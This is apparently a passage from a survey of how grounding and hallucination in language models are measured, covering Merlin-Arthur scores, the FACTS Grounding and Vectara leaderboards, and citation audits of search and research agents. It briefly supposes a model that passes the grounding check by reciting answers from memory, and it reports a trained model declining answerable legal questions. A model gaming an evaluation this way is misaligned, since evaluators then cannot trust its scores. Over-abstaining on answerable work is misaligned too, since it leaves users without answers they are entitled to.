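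Deiseroth and colleagues accept a correct answer on Morgana's version because some evidence may survive. If Morgana hides A and D, for instance, B and C still support the district. But the rule also rewards a model for recalling the answer when no evidence is left. In an Aleph Alpha article also titled *Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu describes a stricter rule for later experiments, under which Arthur must abstain. This rule stops rewarding recall, but it penalizes a grounded answer whenever Morgana has missed some of the evidence.

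### What the grounding score guarantees

The method also yields a grounding score, which Deiseroth and colleagues calculate from two error rates. The completeness error ε_c is how often Arthur fails to answer correctly from Merlin's version. The soundness error ε_s is how often Morgana's version leads it to a wrong answer. To keep general ability out of the score, they count only questions that Arthur answers correctly from the full text. The two rates combine into an effective error e:

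e = ε_c + ε_s / (1 − ε_c + ε_s)

score = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H is the entropy, or uncertainty in bits, of a yes-or-no outcome. The calculation treats every response as either correct or incorrect, so there is at most one bit to learn. If both error rates are 10%, e is 20%, H is 0.72 bits and the score is 0.28. The score is a lower bound on how much information the selected passages carry about the correct outcome. It falls quickly as errors rise because even a few unpredictable mistakes add a lot of uncertainty.

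The bound assumes that correct and incorrect outcomes are about equally common, that the telling features are not concentrated in one of the two classes, and that Morgana is at least as good at finding misleading selections as Merlin is at finding helpful ones. Parcalabescu writes that a weak Morgana only makes the score pessimistic, but the formula implies that it makes the score too high. If both measured errors are 5%, the score is 0.53. If a better adversary could have fooled the model 20% of the time, the true score would be 0.23. This is less worrying because she also reports that the sentences the program picks agree closely with an exhaustive search. Redundant evidence is still a likely weak point, as it is for leave-one-out.

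The score is good evidence that a model answers only when the supporting text is present, which matters a great deal for closed-world grounding. It doesn't prove that the content of the answer came from that text, so Parcalabescu goes too far in describing it as the share of the answer that provably came from the document. A model could check whether the text contains a sentence about the museum's district, recite the district from memory if it does, and abstain if it doesn't. This model would get a perfect score. Changing "Old Docks" to "Riverside" in the text would expose it, but Merlin and Morgana only hide text. Both error rates are averages over a test set, so a high score doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is grounded.

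Some published scores are hard to reconcile with the formula. For Qwen3-4B on one set of trivia questions, the paper reports 98% completeness and 92% soundness after ordinary training, and 100% completeness and 85% soundness after Merlin-Arthur training. From these figures, the formula gives scores of about 0.55 and 0.44, but the paper reports 0.17 and 0.55, which reverses the ranking.

The changes in behaviour are easier to interpret. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several passages, Llama-3.2-1B avoided a wrong answer on 35% of Morgana's versions before training, 26% after ordinary training and 90% after Merlin-Arthur training. Its accuracy on the full text was 80% after ordinary training and 83% after Merlin-Arthur training. The later experiments covered four models with up to 32 billion weights and five question-answering sets. Merlin-Arthur training reduced wrong answers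 on insufficient text by up to 35 percentage points compared with the original models, and by 18 to 20 points compared with ordinary training. Every model was instructed to abstain when the text lacked the answer.

A test on German legal files is more informative, because the model had not trained on that task. It had 100 questions about whether the case file for a hydrogen pipeline showed that the project met a particular legal condition. The file did not settle 22 of them. A 30-billion-weight model trained with a reinforcement-learning version of the method recognized 20 of the 22 as unsettled, compared with 11 for the same model without it. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 recognized 16 and the newer Opus 5 only 6.

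The trained model gave 5 wrong verdicts in all, against 15 for Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 had the highest overall accuracy, which implies that the trained model declined to answer at least 10 of the 78 questions that could be answered from the file. Aleph Alpha ran the comparison itself and asked each question once. A law firm might still prefer the trained model, since a lawyer can follow up an abstention but may never notice a confident wrong verdict.

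## Benchmark scores of current models and how far to trust them

Automatic checkers also produce the public scores that developers use to compare their models. Two leaderboards rank models on how well they keep to a supplied text. Google's FACTS Grounding uses many kinds of requests, while Vectara's leaderboard uses only summaries.

### What FACTS Grounding measures

FACTS Grounding has 1,719 prompts. Each contains a web document, a request that the document can satisfy, and an instruction to use only that document. Jacovi and colleagues published 860 of the prompts and held back the other 859 to keep developers from tuning their models to the whole test. Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, keeps the private prompts, tests the leading models and hosts the results, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

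The longest documents have 32,000 tokens, but the average is 2,500, or roughly 1,900 words. The prompt writers were told to avoid anything that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning. Real work on legal or medical files is often harder.

Language models then judge each response in two ways. A response fails the grounding check if even one claim that carries information lacks support in the prompt.

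That rule alone would reward models for saying very little, so the judges also check that a response is eligible, meaning that it properly addresses the request. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is that the company "faced challenges". This is grounded, but it counts as a failure because it is useless to the user.

The eligibility check was weak in the original version. Jacovi and colleagues tested it on 450 labelled responses, and the three judges matched the labels 67% to 70% of the time. The published error rates imply that two-thirds of the responses had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have scored 67%. The check also disqualified a response only if all three judges found it ineligible, so it removed only the worst answers.

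FACTS Grounding does not test abstention, because every request in it is meant to be answerable from the document. A model that over-answers as badly as GPT-4o did on the Singapore policy questions could still score well. The test also gives a model the same credit for recalling a fact as for reading it in the document, provided the fact matches the document. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen the documents in training, but point out that the requests are new and that all leading models have this advantage.

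### Why Google replaced the judges

The original judges, in December 2024, were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score averaged their verdicts because models tend to favour their own outputs. With one set of judging instructions, GPT-4o passed 98% of the responses that people had labelled ungrounded, but with another, which asked for structured output, it passed 32%. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven sets and kept the best one for each judge.

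Version 2, from December 2025, uses the same prompts but has two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with slightly different instructions. Cheng and colleagues compared old and new judges on 320 responses that people had rated. They published percentages, which imply that 252 of the responses were grounded and 68 were not. The counts in this table follow from those percentages:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly failed (of 252) |
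|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old instructions | 10 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old instructions | 19 | 54 |
| GPT-4o, old instructions | 20 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new instructions | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5, new instructions | 46 | 69 |

The old judges missed most of the ungrounded responses. The new ones catch many more, but they also reject many responses that people had accepted. Gemini 2.5 Flash still misses just over half of the ungrounded responses, and GPT-5 about a third.

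Plain accuracy would have led to a bad choice of judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 80.9% of the responses, more than any other judge tested, mainly because it passed nearly all of them and most were grounded. Passing every response would have scored 78.8%, higher than either of the new judges. Cheng and colleagues instead chose their judge by macro-F1, which gives the less common ungrounded class equal weight.

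### Scores at launch and in 2026

These are some of the first scores under the new judges. The right-hand column shows how many questions each model answered correctly from memory in another part of the same benchmark suite:

| Model | Grounding | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
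| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8% | 29.0% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.5% |

Most grounding scores have a margin of error of about two points either way, so the models in second, third and fourth place are effectively tied. Newer models did not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro answered much better from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored five points lower on grounding, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5.

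The suite's overall score, the FACTS Score, is a poor guide to how well a model grounds its answers because it averages grounding with tests of memory, web search and questions about images. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked eighth of 15 on the FACTS Score but second on grounding, while o3 ranked fifth overall and fourteenth on grounding.

Scores from before December 2025 aren't comparable with these. At the original launch, Google DeepMind (2024) reported a top score of 83.6%, for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, which collects developer-reported scores, lists a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, but the model scored 74.2% under the new judges. The two versions may differ, but most of the drop probably comes from the stricter judges.

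The top score has since risen. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) ranked GPT-5.2 first in March 2026, with 76.17%. According to a second-hand reading of Kaggle's board on 5 November 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 80.1%, Gemini 4 Argon 73.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 62.4%.

### What a perfectly grounded model would score

Both judges wrongly failed some grounded responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 210 of the 252 (83.3%), and GPT-5 passed 183 (72.6%). The leaderboard averages the two judges, so at these rates a model whose responses were all grounded and eligible would score about 78%, a figure Cheng and colleagues do not give.

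The same arithmetic gives a score for a model with an unsupported claim in every response. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the 68 ungrounded responses and GPT-5 passed 22, which averages to about 42%. If g is the share of a model's responses that are grounded, and all are eligible, then

score ≈ 42% + 36% × g

A model that is never grounded and one that is always grounded would score only 36 points apart. If the judges made the same errors with every model, one point on the leaderboard would represent nearly three points of real difference, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would mean that about 90% of its responses were grounded. These judges may be able to measure only a few more points of improvement on grounding, although Cheng and colleagues write that the top FACTS Score of 69% leaves considerable headroom.

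The range was even narrower with the old judges. Based on their error rates on the same 320 responses, a perfectly grounded model would score about 89% and a wholly ungrounded one 76%. Replacing these judges lowered the scores but made them much more informative.

However, GPT-6 Astra's real score of 80.1% is above the new range's supposed maximum, and o4-mini's 29.3% is far below its supposed minimum. The judges' error rates on the test set therefore do not apply exactly to every model.

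Several things could explain the mismatch. The test set is small, so sampling error alone could put the maximum between about 73% and 83% and the minimum between about 30% and 54%. Ineligible responses lower a model's score further, which would help explain o4-mini's result. Some of the human ratings may also be wrong. Rashkin and colleagues found that ordinary annotators were more lenient than experts, so some of the responses that GPT-5 failed but the human raters passed may have contained unsupported claims.

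Judges may also find some models' writing easier to check than others'. A model that paraphrases freely may fail more often than one that stays close to the document's wording, even when its claims are equally well supported. If the judges wrongly failed 20% of one perfectly grounded model's responses and 27% of another's, the two models would score 80% and 73%. That seven-point gap is about the same as the one between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and it is smaller than the ten-point gap between the two judges' own rates of wrongly failing responses (17% and 27%).

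Claude Opus 5.5's 62.4% is harder to explain by judge error. If all its responses were grounded and eligible, the judges would have to be wrongly failing 38% of them, well above the rate measured for either judge. More likely, the model adds more unsupported material than GPT-6 Astra does, or more of its responses are ineligible. This assumes that Kaggle still uses the December 2025 judges. Changing the judges would alter all these figures, as it did before.

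Favouritism by the judge models could also affect the scores. Version 2 dropped the only judge made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. When version 2 launched, the top four models on grounding all came from Google and OpenAI, and two of the top three were the judges. Favouritism can't be the main influence on the ranking, since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini came last, but it could easily account for a few points near the top.

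The published margins of error do not cover any of these problems. They show how much a score might change with a different sample of prompts, assuming the judges are right.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Since 2023, Vectara, the company behind the HHEM checker, has ranked models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. By late 2025 the leading models had very similar scores on its original leaderboard, so Vectara introduced a harder one. The new dataset has about 7,700 articles instead of 1,000 and covers ten subjects, including law, medicine and finance. Some articles are as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are simple, such as a personal account of panic attacks, and the rest are complex, such as a technical manual on how an electronic chip starts up. Vectara keeps the articles private.

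The prompt tells the model to summarize the passage in no more than a fifth of its length, using only the passage, without inferring anything or using its own knowledge. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a fixed sentence saying it cannot summarize the text. HHEM then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

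The ban on inference is stricter than closed-world grounding, which can allow a summary to include a figure calculated from two dates in the passage.

Hallucination rates were much higher on the new articles than on the old ones. Longer and more complex articles led to more hallucinations. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model, had the lowest rate of the widely used models, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6% and ranked outside the top 25. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%.

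With so many articles, chance has little effect on the results. At a hallucination rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 0.7 points, compared with 1.9 points for 1,000 articles. But a larger dataset doesn't correct the checker's mistakes. Suppose HHEM catches half of the summaries with hallucinations and wrongly flags 3% of the others. A model that hallucinated in 20% of its summaries would then have a measured rate of 12.4%, and a model that never hallucinated would have a measured rate of 3%.

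Those error rates are invented, because Vectara's announcement gives none for the commercial version of HHEM it uses. The small open version did poorly on human-labelled summaries, and Vectara researchers Tamber and colleagues built a separate leaderboard around FaithJudge to get more reliable results. Vectara also sells HHEM and a product that corrects hallucinations, so it benefits commercially if hallucinations look common.

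Longer summaries are more likely to be flagged because they make more claims. If 1% of a model's claims are unsupported, independently of one another, about 5% of its five-claim summaries will contain a hallucination, compared with 14% of its fifteen-claim summaries. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, so readers can take length into account when comparing models. FACTS Grounding has the same bias against long responses, though its eligibility check discourages very short ones.

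Refusals also affect the rate, because Vectara divides the number of flagged summaries by the number of summaries the model wrote. Suppose a model summarizes 1,000 articles and HHEM flags 100 of the summaries, a rate of 10%. If the model instead refuses the 50 hardest articles, and 30 of the flagged summaries were of those articles, its rate falls to 70 out of 950, or 7.4%. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarized, and its chart of the top 25 includes only models that summarized at least 95%.

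### Whether reasoning makes models less faithful

Vectara's launch results drew attention to models that reason at length before they answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had hallucination rates above 10%, as did Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning itself may make models less faithful to a text, but these rates alone don't establish that.

The leaderboard can't establish this, because it compares models that also differ in size, training and style. A reasoning model might write longer summaries, for example, or draw correct inferences that the prompt forbids. A fair test would run the same model with reasoning on and off.

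In Zhang and colleagues' tests of Qwen models, reasoning usually increased over-answering, but it also helped at least one model follow false passages. Reasoning seems to make a model more likely to answer, which is harmful when the document contains no answer and can be helpful when it does. Vectara's articles nearly always contain enough to summarize, so over-answering doesn't explain the high hallucination rates there.

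Reasoning models do not consistently score higher or lower on FACTS Grounding either. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored lower than GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers. But two other reasoning models did well: GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score at launch. In 2026, later OpenAI models had the highest scores, first GPT-5.2 and then GPT-6 Astra.

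Newer reasoning models can do very well on one leaderboard while others still do badly on the other. Gemini 4 Argon's 12.1% in Vectara's test is only slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%. Without a comparison of reasoning on and off on the same articles, Vectara's results show at most that several popular reasoning models were worse than some smaller models at short summaries, as judged by HHEM.

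### Hallucination rates in tests without documents

Some widely quoted hallucination rates have nothing to do with supplied documents. AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions that a model must answer from memory. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4.3% there and 12.1% on Vectara's leaderboard, but these two percentages measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | What it divides by |
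|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding score | Responses that are grounded and eligible, averaged over the judges | All responses |
| Vectara hallucination rate | Summaries that HHEM flags | Summaries the model wrote, excluding refusals |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions, excluding correct answers |

The AA-Omniscience rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 1,000 of 2,000 questions correctly, abstains on 957 and answers 43 wrongly, its rate is 43 out of 1,000, or 4.3%, although only about 2% of all its replies are wrong. A model that answered almost no questions correctly would also have a low rate if it abstained on nearly all the others.

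The memory test in the FACTS suite shows how much this choice of denominator matters. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and declined 67.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly and declined 1.4%. The remaining replies were wrong. As a share of the replies that were not correct, they give a hallucination rate of about 20% for GPT-5 mini and 94% for Gemini 3 Pro. As a share of all replies, Gemini's rate was only about six points higher, and it gave almost five times as many correct answers.

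Gemini 4 Argon's 4.3% therefore means that it usually abstains when its memory fails, which is useful. But a model that does this can still add unsupported details when it summarizes a supplied article, which is what Vectara tests. HHEM judged that Argon did so in about one summary in eight.

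## Audits of citations in working search and research systems

Leaderboards such as FACTS Grounding give the model a document to answer from. A search assistant or research agent finds its own sources on the web, writes an answer and attaches links. To audit such a system, a person or a program opens the cited pages and compares them with the answer. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang published the first such audit, which covered search engines that write answers.

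### From a fixed corpus to cited pages

Closed-world grounding needs a fixed corpus, and the open web isn't one. It changes daily, nobody can read all of it, and somewhere on it there is support for almost any claim, including false ones. Auditors therefore ask whether each claim follows from the source cited for it. In the earlier formula for a grounded answer, the sources cited for a claim c, written S_c, take the place of the corpus:

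S_c ∪ K ⊨ c for every claim c in the answer

If an assistant writes that the Harbour Museum exhibits ships and links to a visitor's blog that describes them, the claim passes. If the assistant links to a page of opening hours instead, the claim fails, even if ten other pages mention the ships. A claim without a citation also fails, unless it follows from the permitted background knowledge K alone.

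Like the "according to" test, this one ignores contrary evidence in other sources and can't show whether the model used the page it cites.

An audit that doesn't separate wrong citations from wrong claims is hard to interpret. The judging prompt for *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, requires a model to give separate verdicts on each claim's citation and its factual accuracy. The factual verdict can use any evidence supplied, but the citation verdict uses only the sources originally cited. A citation that doesn't support the claim therefore fails even if another source confirms the claim.

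### How a citation fails

Take the claim "The Harbour Museum opened in 1931 and exhibits ships", with one link attached:

| What is wrong | Example | How an auditor finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The link leads to a page that nobody ever published | Open the link |
| The source is real but does not support the claim | The page contains only the museum's address | Read the page |
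| The source supports part of the claim | The page gives 1931 but does not mention ships | Check each part of the claim against the page |
| The source supports the claim but is wrong | The page gives 1931, and the museum opened in 1913 | Compare the page with better sources |

Each fault takes more work to find than the one above it, so low-effort audits check only for the first few. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, observes that the usual display of citations often establishes only whether a source exists, and sometimes not even that.

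For *Prompt matters*, two reviewers checked the sources that chatbots cited in answers about a urological condition. Some links led to a different source from the one named, and a strict auditor would fail these citations even though the linked page did contain the information.

### Links to pages that apparently never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their program requested each web address. If the request failed, it looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had existed and later gone offline. The researchers counted the rest as hallucinated:

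hallucinated links = dead links − dead links with an archived copy

Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were hallucinated by this definition. Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates conservative lower bounds, which seems too confident because a real page that the archive never copied also counts as hallucinated once it goes offline.

They also conclude that deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invent links more often than models that run a single search (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two agents. Google's, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 13.3%, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%, below the average for the single-search models. The combined figure mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links. It cited an average of 113 links per question, about 15 of which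 led to pages that apparently never existed.

Of the dead links from OpenAI's agent, 65% had archived copies, which suggests that the agent had found real pages through an out-of-date index. Four of OpenAI's single-search models produced roughly 110 dead links in total, none of which had archived copies. Those models probably wrote some addresses without retrieving the pages, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

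Dead links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them revise their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links it had already flagged.

A model that has to replace a dead link may pick a live page on the same subject that doesn't contain the claim, and the link-checking tool would approve it. *BizSage* (2026), which describes a research system for business scholars, includes an audit of rival systems' references. One rival, InternAgent-1.5, had only five invented references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. Testing web addresses would not catch that fault. A competitor ran the audit, so the comparison needs some caution.

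### Real sources that do not support the claim

In 2023 the legal research company Casetext advertised "eliminating" hallucinations through retrieval, and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024; published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025) tested these promises in the first preregistered evaluation of AI legal research tools, meaning that the researchers committed to a design before seeing any results. It covered LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose chatbot used for comparison.

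The Stanford audit distinguishes wrong answers, which misstate the law, from misgrounded ones, which may state the law correctly but cite a case or statute that does not support the statement. If a lawyer copies a misgrounded answer into a brief, the opposing side will probably notice that the citation does not support the argument. A company could keep a promise of hallucination-free citations, in a narrow sense, by linking only to cases that exist, even if they do not support the answers.

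SourceCheckup, an audit published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tested whether the sources that language models cited supported their medical statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the audit found that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model could retrieve documents.

### *HalluHard* and the effect of web search

*HalluHard*, a benchmark from February 2026, provides the most detailed figures on this problem. Its definition of hallucination excludes claims that a model's parametric knowledge supports. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-ups. The model must cite sources in the text of its answers. A judging program then searches for the cited works, downloads their full text (including PDFs) and checks whether they support the answers.

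The scoring is stricter than the benchmark's definition because the judge looks for evidence in the cited material. If the model recalls a correct claim and cites a paper that doesn't support it, the claim would meet the definition but should fail the judge's check.

For the three subjects other than programming, the researchers used 100 opening questions each and sampled up to five claims from every answer, or at most 1,500 claims per subject. The table gives the share of claims that failed:

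| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% |

With programming included, the two models with search averaged 38.2% and 30.2%, and Claude's average was the best of any configuration tested. Search helped a lot with research and medicine but did not help GPT-5.2 with legal cases.

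These are rates per claim, so they look better than they should beside the legal audit's rates per answer.

For the research questions, the published results separate references that fail from content that the reference does not support. Many claims fail both checks. Assuming that a claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either one, subtracting the reference failures from the total leaves the claims that had a sound reference but unsupported content:

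| Model | Reference fails | Reference is sound, content unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It also halved the share of Claude's claims that misreported a sound reference, but hardly changed that share for GPT-5.2. A reader who checked only whether GPT-5.2's references existed would have seen a large improvement with search but missed most of the remaining errors.

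Part of the reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results but the judge could read in full. The models had only a paper's title and perhaps its abstract, and had to guess at the details. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, and Claude cited more encyclopedias, which probably explains some of Claude's advantage, though a scientist might still prefer a research paper as a source.

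Incorrect references can also recur after follow-up questions, because the model's input then includes its earlier answers. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later in the conversation.

### Correct answers that the links do not fully support

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, became both more accurate and harder to verify. Oumi, an AI start-up, audited them for the *New York Times* in late 2025 and again in early 2026. Its program captured each summary and collected text from the linked pages. GPT-5 judged whether the answer was correct, and Oumi's own HallOumi++ judged whether the linked pages supported each sentence. Oumi then adjusted the totals for the judges' error rates, which people had measured by hand.

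The first two rows below come from The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, and the third follows from them:

| | With Gemini 2 | With Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers that were both correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

An ordinary accuracy test would have recorded only the improvement. "Not fully supported" includes partial support, so many of these summaries may have had a link that confirmed the main answer but not some added detail. That matters little for a quick question, but someone who clicks the link to confirm the added detail won't find it there.

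Google replied that the study has "serious holes". Its choice of questions is a real weakness. According to Search Engine Land, Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a standard test of factual accuracy, so the rates may be quite different for ordinary Google searches. The checker could also have missed support elsewhere on a page, because Oumi's program extracted the fragment that the summary claimed to use. These problems affect the two rates more than the change between them, since Oumi ran the same experiment with both versions. If the newer summaries were longer, though, their length could explain part of the rise.

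### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists assess more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The journalists came from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and worked in 14 languages. They graded the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

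The most widely quoted result is that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. That figure covers all the criteria, so an answer could fail for leaving out context even if every claim matched its source. The closest measure of grounding is the 31% of answers with a significant sourcing problem, such as attributing an incorrect claim to a broadcaster that never made it. The journalists found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in a fifth of the answers.

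Gemini accounts for much of the 31% sourcing figure. In the full report by the EBU and BBC, 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. If the four supplied equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 17%. Reporting 31% as the rate for "AI assistants" therefore overstates the problem for those three and understates it for Gemini.

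ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the assistants' rate of significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study, in February 2025, to 37% in the new one. The 37% figure presumably covers only the BBC's part of the new study, since the rate across all the broadcasters was 45%.

### Long reports by research agents

There are more opportunities for error in a long report. Research agents often divide the work among sub-agents, so that several search and write short notes while a writing agent turns the notes into the report. If a sub-agent misreads a page, the writing agent can follow the note exactly and still produce a claim that the page doesn't support.

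*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces mistakes in a research report to the sub-agent responsible. Human annotators compare a sentence from the report with everything the writing agent received, including the plan, the research notes and the list of web addresses the sub-agents had verified. The instructions warn annotators that each note numbers its references separately, so source 3 in one note is not source 3 in another. A writing agent that confuses these numbers attaches a real source to the wrong claim, and an auditor who sees only the finished report can't distinguish this error from a misreading of the source.

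Revision can damage citations that were good in the first draft. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested agents on revising their own reports. After the Sonar agent reviewed its own work, 68% of its reports contained no citations. OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11.2 citations per report. Someone who asks for a small change to a well-sourced report should therefore check the sources again, including those for passages that were not supposed to change.

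*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that developers should build agents so that every key claim links to specific evidence. Many systems already log the agent's actions. A log can show that the agent opened 60 pages, but not which of them supports the third sentence of the conclusion.

### Sound readings of bad sources

A citation can pass every check described so far and still mislead, because a faithful summary of a mistaken source is also mistaken. The Decoder reports that in the AI Overviews audit, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common of the 5,380 sources Google cited. Facebook appeared in 5% of the correct answers and 7% of the incorrect ones, a small difference that doesn't show that Facebook caused the errors.

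Old pages cause the same problem. DW, the German international broadcaster, found that one of the news answers still named Jens Stoltenberg as Secretary General of NATO after Mark Rutte had taken over. Thousands of news articles from Stoltenberg's time in office would support that answer, though the model may also have recalled it from training.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, conclude that checking a research report against its own citations is not enough, because the cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and some claims combine several papers without citing any. Their checking agent searches the wider literature and marks each claim as supported, inconclusive or contradictory.

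They are right for someone deciding whether to act on a report. But their test measures something different from a citation audit, and it loses the audit's main advantage, which is that the auditor has to read only the cited pages. The verdict also depends on what the search happens to find. Running the citation check first and keeping its result separate, as in the two verdicts for *CompareDR*, avoids most of the conflict.

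### How reliable the auditors are

Huang and colleagues also tested how well people check claims, recruiting PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist proposed research questions in an area where they had published as first author, then checked claims from the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. For every simple, well-cited statement among these tests, there were four real sentences that the researchers had altered to introduce an error, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing qualification.

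The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden tests right, although they knew that the batch contained tests and that their full payment depended on passing them. The tests had four altered claims for every sound one, so a person who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%, if any form of rejection counted as correct. On the same assumption, the specialists must have missed between a quarter and a half of the altered claims.

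The specialists were much more accurate in later rounds, when AI agents challenged the existing labels with evidence and the specialists decided each dispute. Their accuracy was 90.9% after four rounds. Some of that gain may come simply from looking at difficult claims again.

Checking a claim against the whole literature is harder than checking it against one cited page, so the 60.8% doesn't apply to the other audits. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators, who had the source in front of them, agreed with one another far more often. Still, the result is a reason for caution with long reports, where a person may have to check hundreds of claims. One expert's review is weak evidence that such a report is sound.

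### Changing products and chosen questions

Every audit describes a product as it was when tested. The Stanford team tested legal tools in 2024, and *HalluHard*'s published scores stop at GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Some faults disappear quickly, as the experiment with dead links showed. An update can also make citations worse while improving answers, as the AI Overviews audit showed, so old results, good or bad, are not a safe guide to the current version.

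An audit's results depend as much on its questions as on its date. *HalluHard* uses deliberately difficult questions, and its rates of 30% and more would probably be lower for everyday ones. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that the adversarial prompts in an audit of five health chatbots limit how far the results apply to routine use.

Even repeating an audit exactly may not settle a dispute between an auditor and a vendor. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, an audit of references in neurocritical care, notes that the same prompt can produce different references each time and that companies update their models rapidly. The cited pages can also change, so an auditor who wants others to be able to check the verdicts has to save each answer with a copy of every page it cites.
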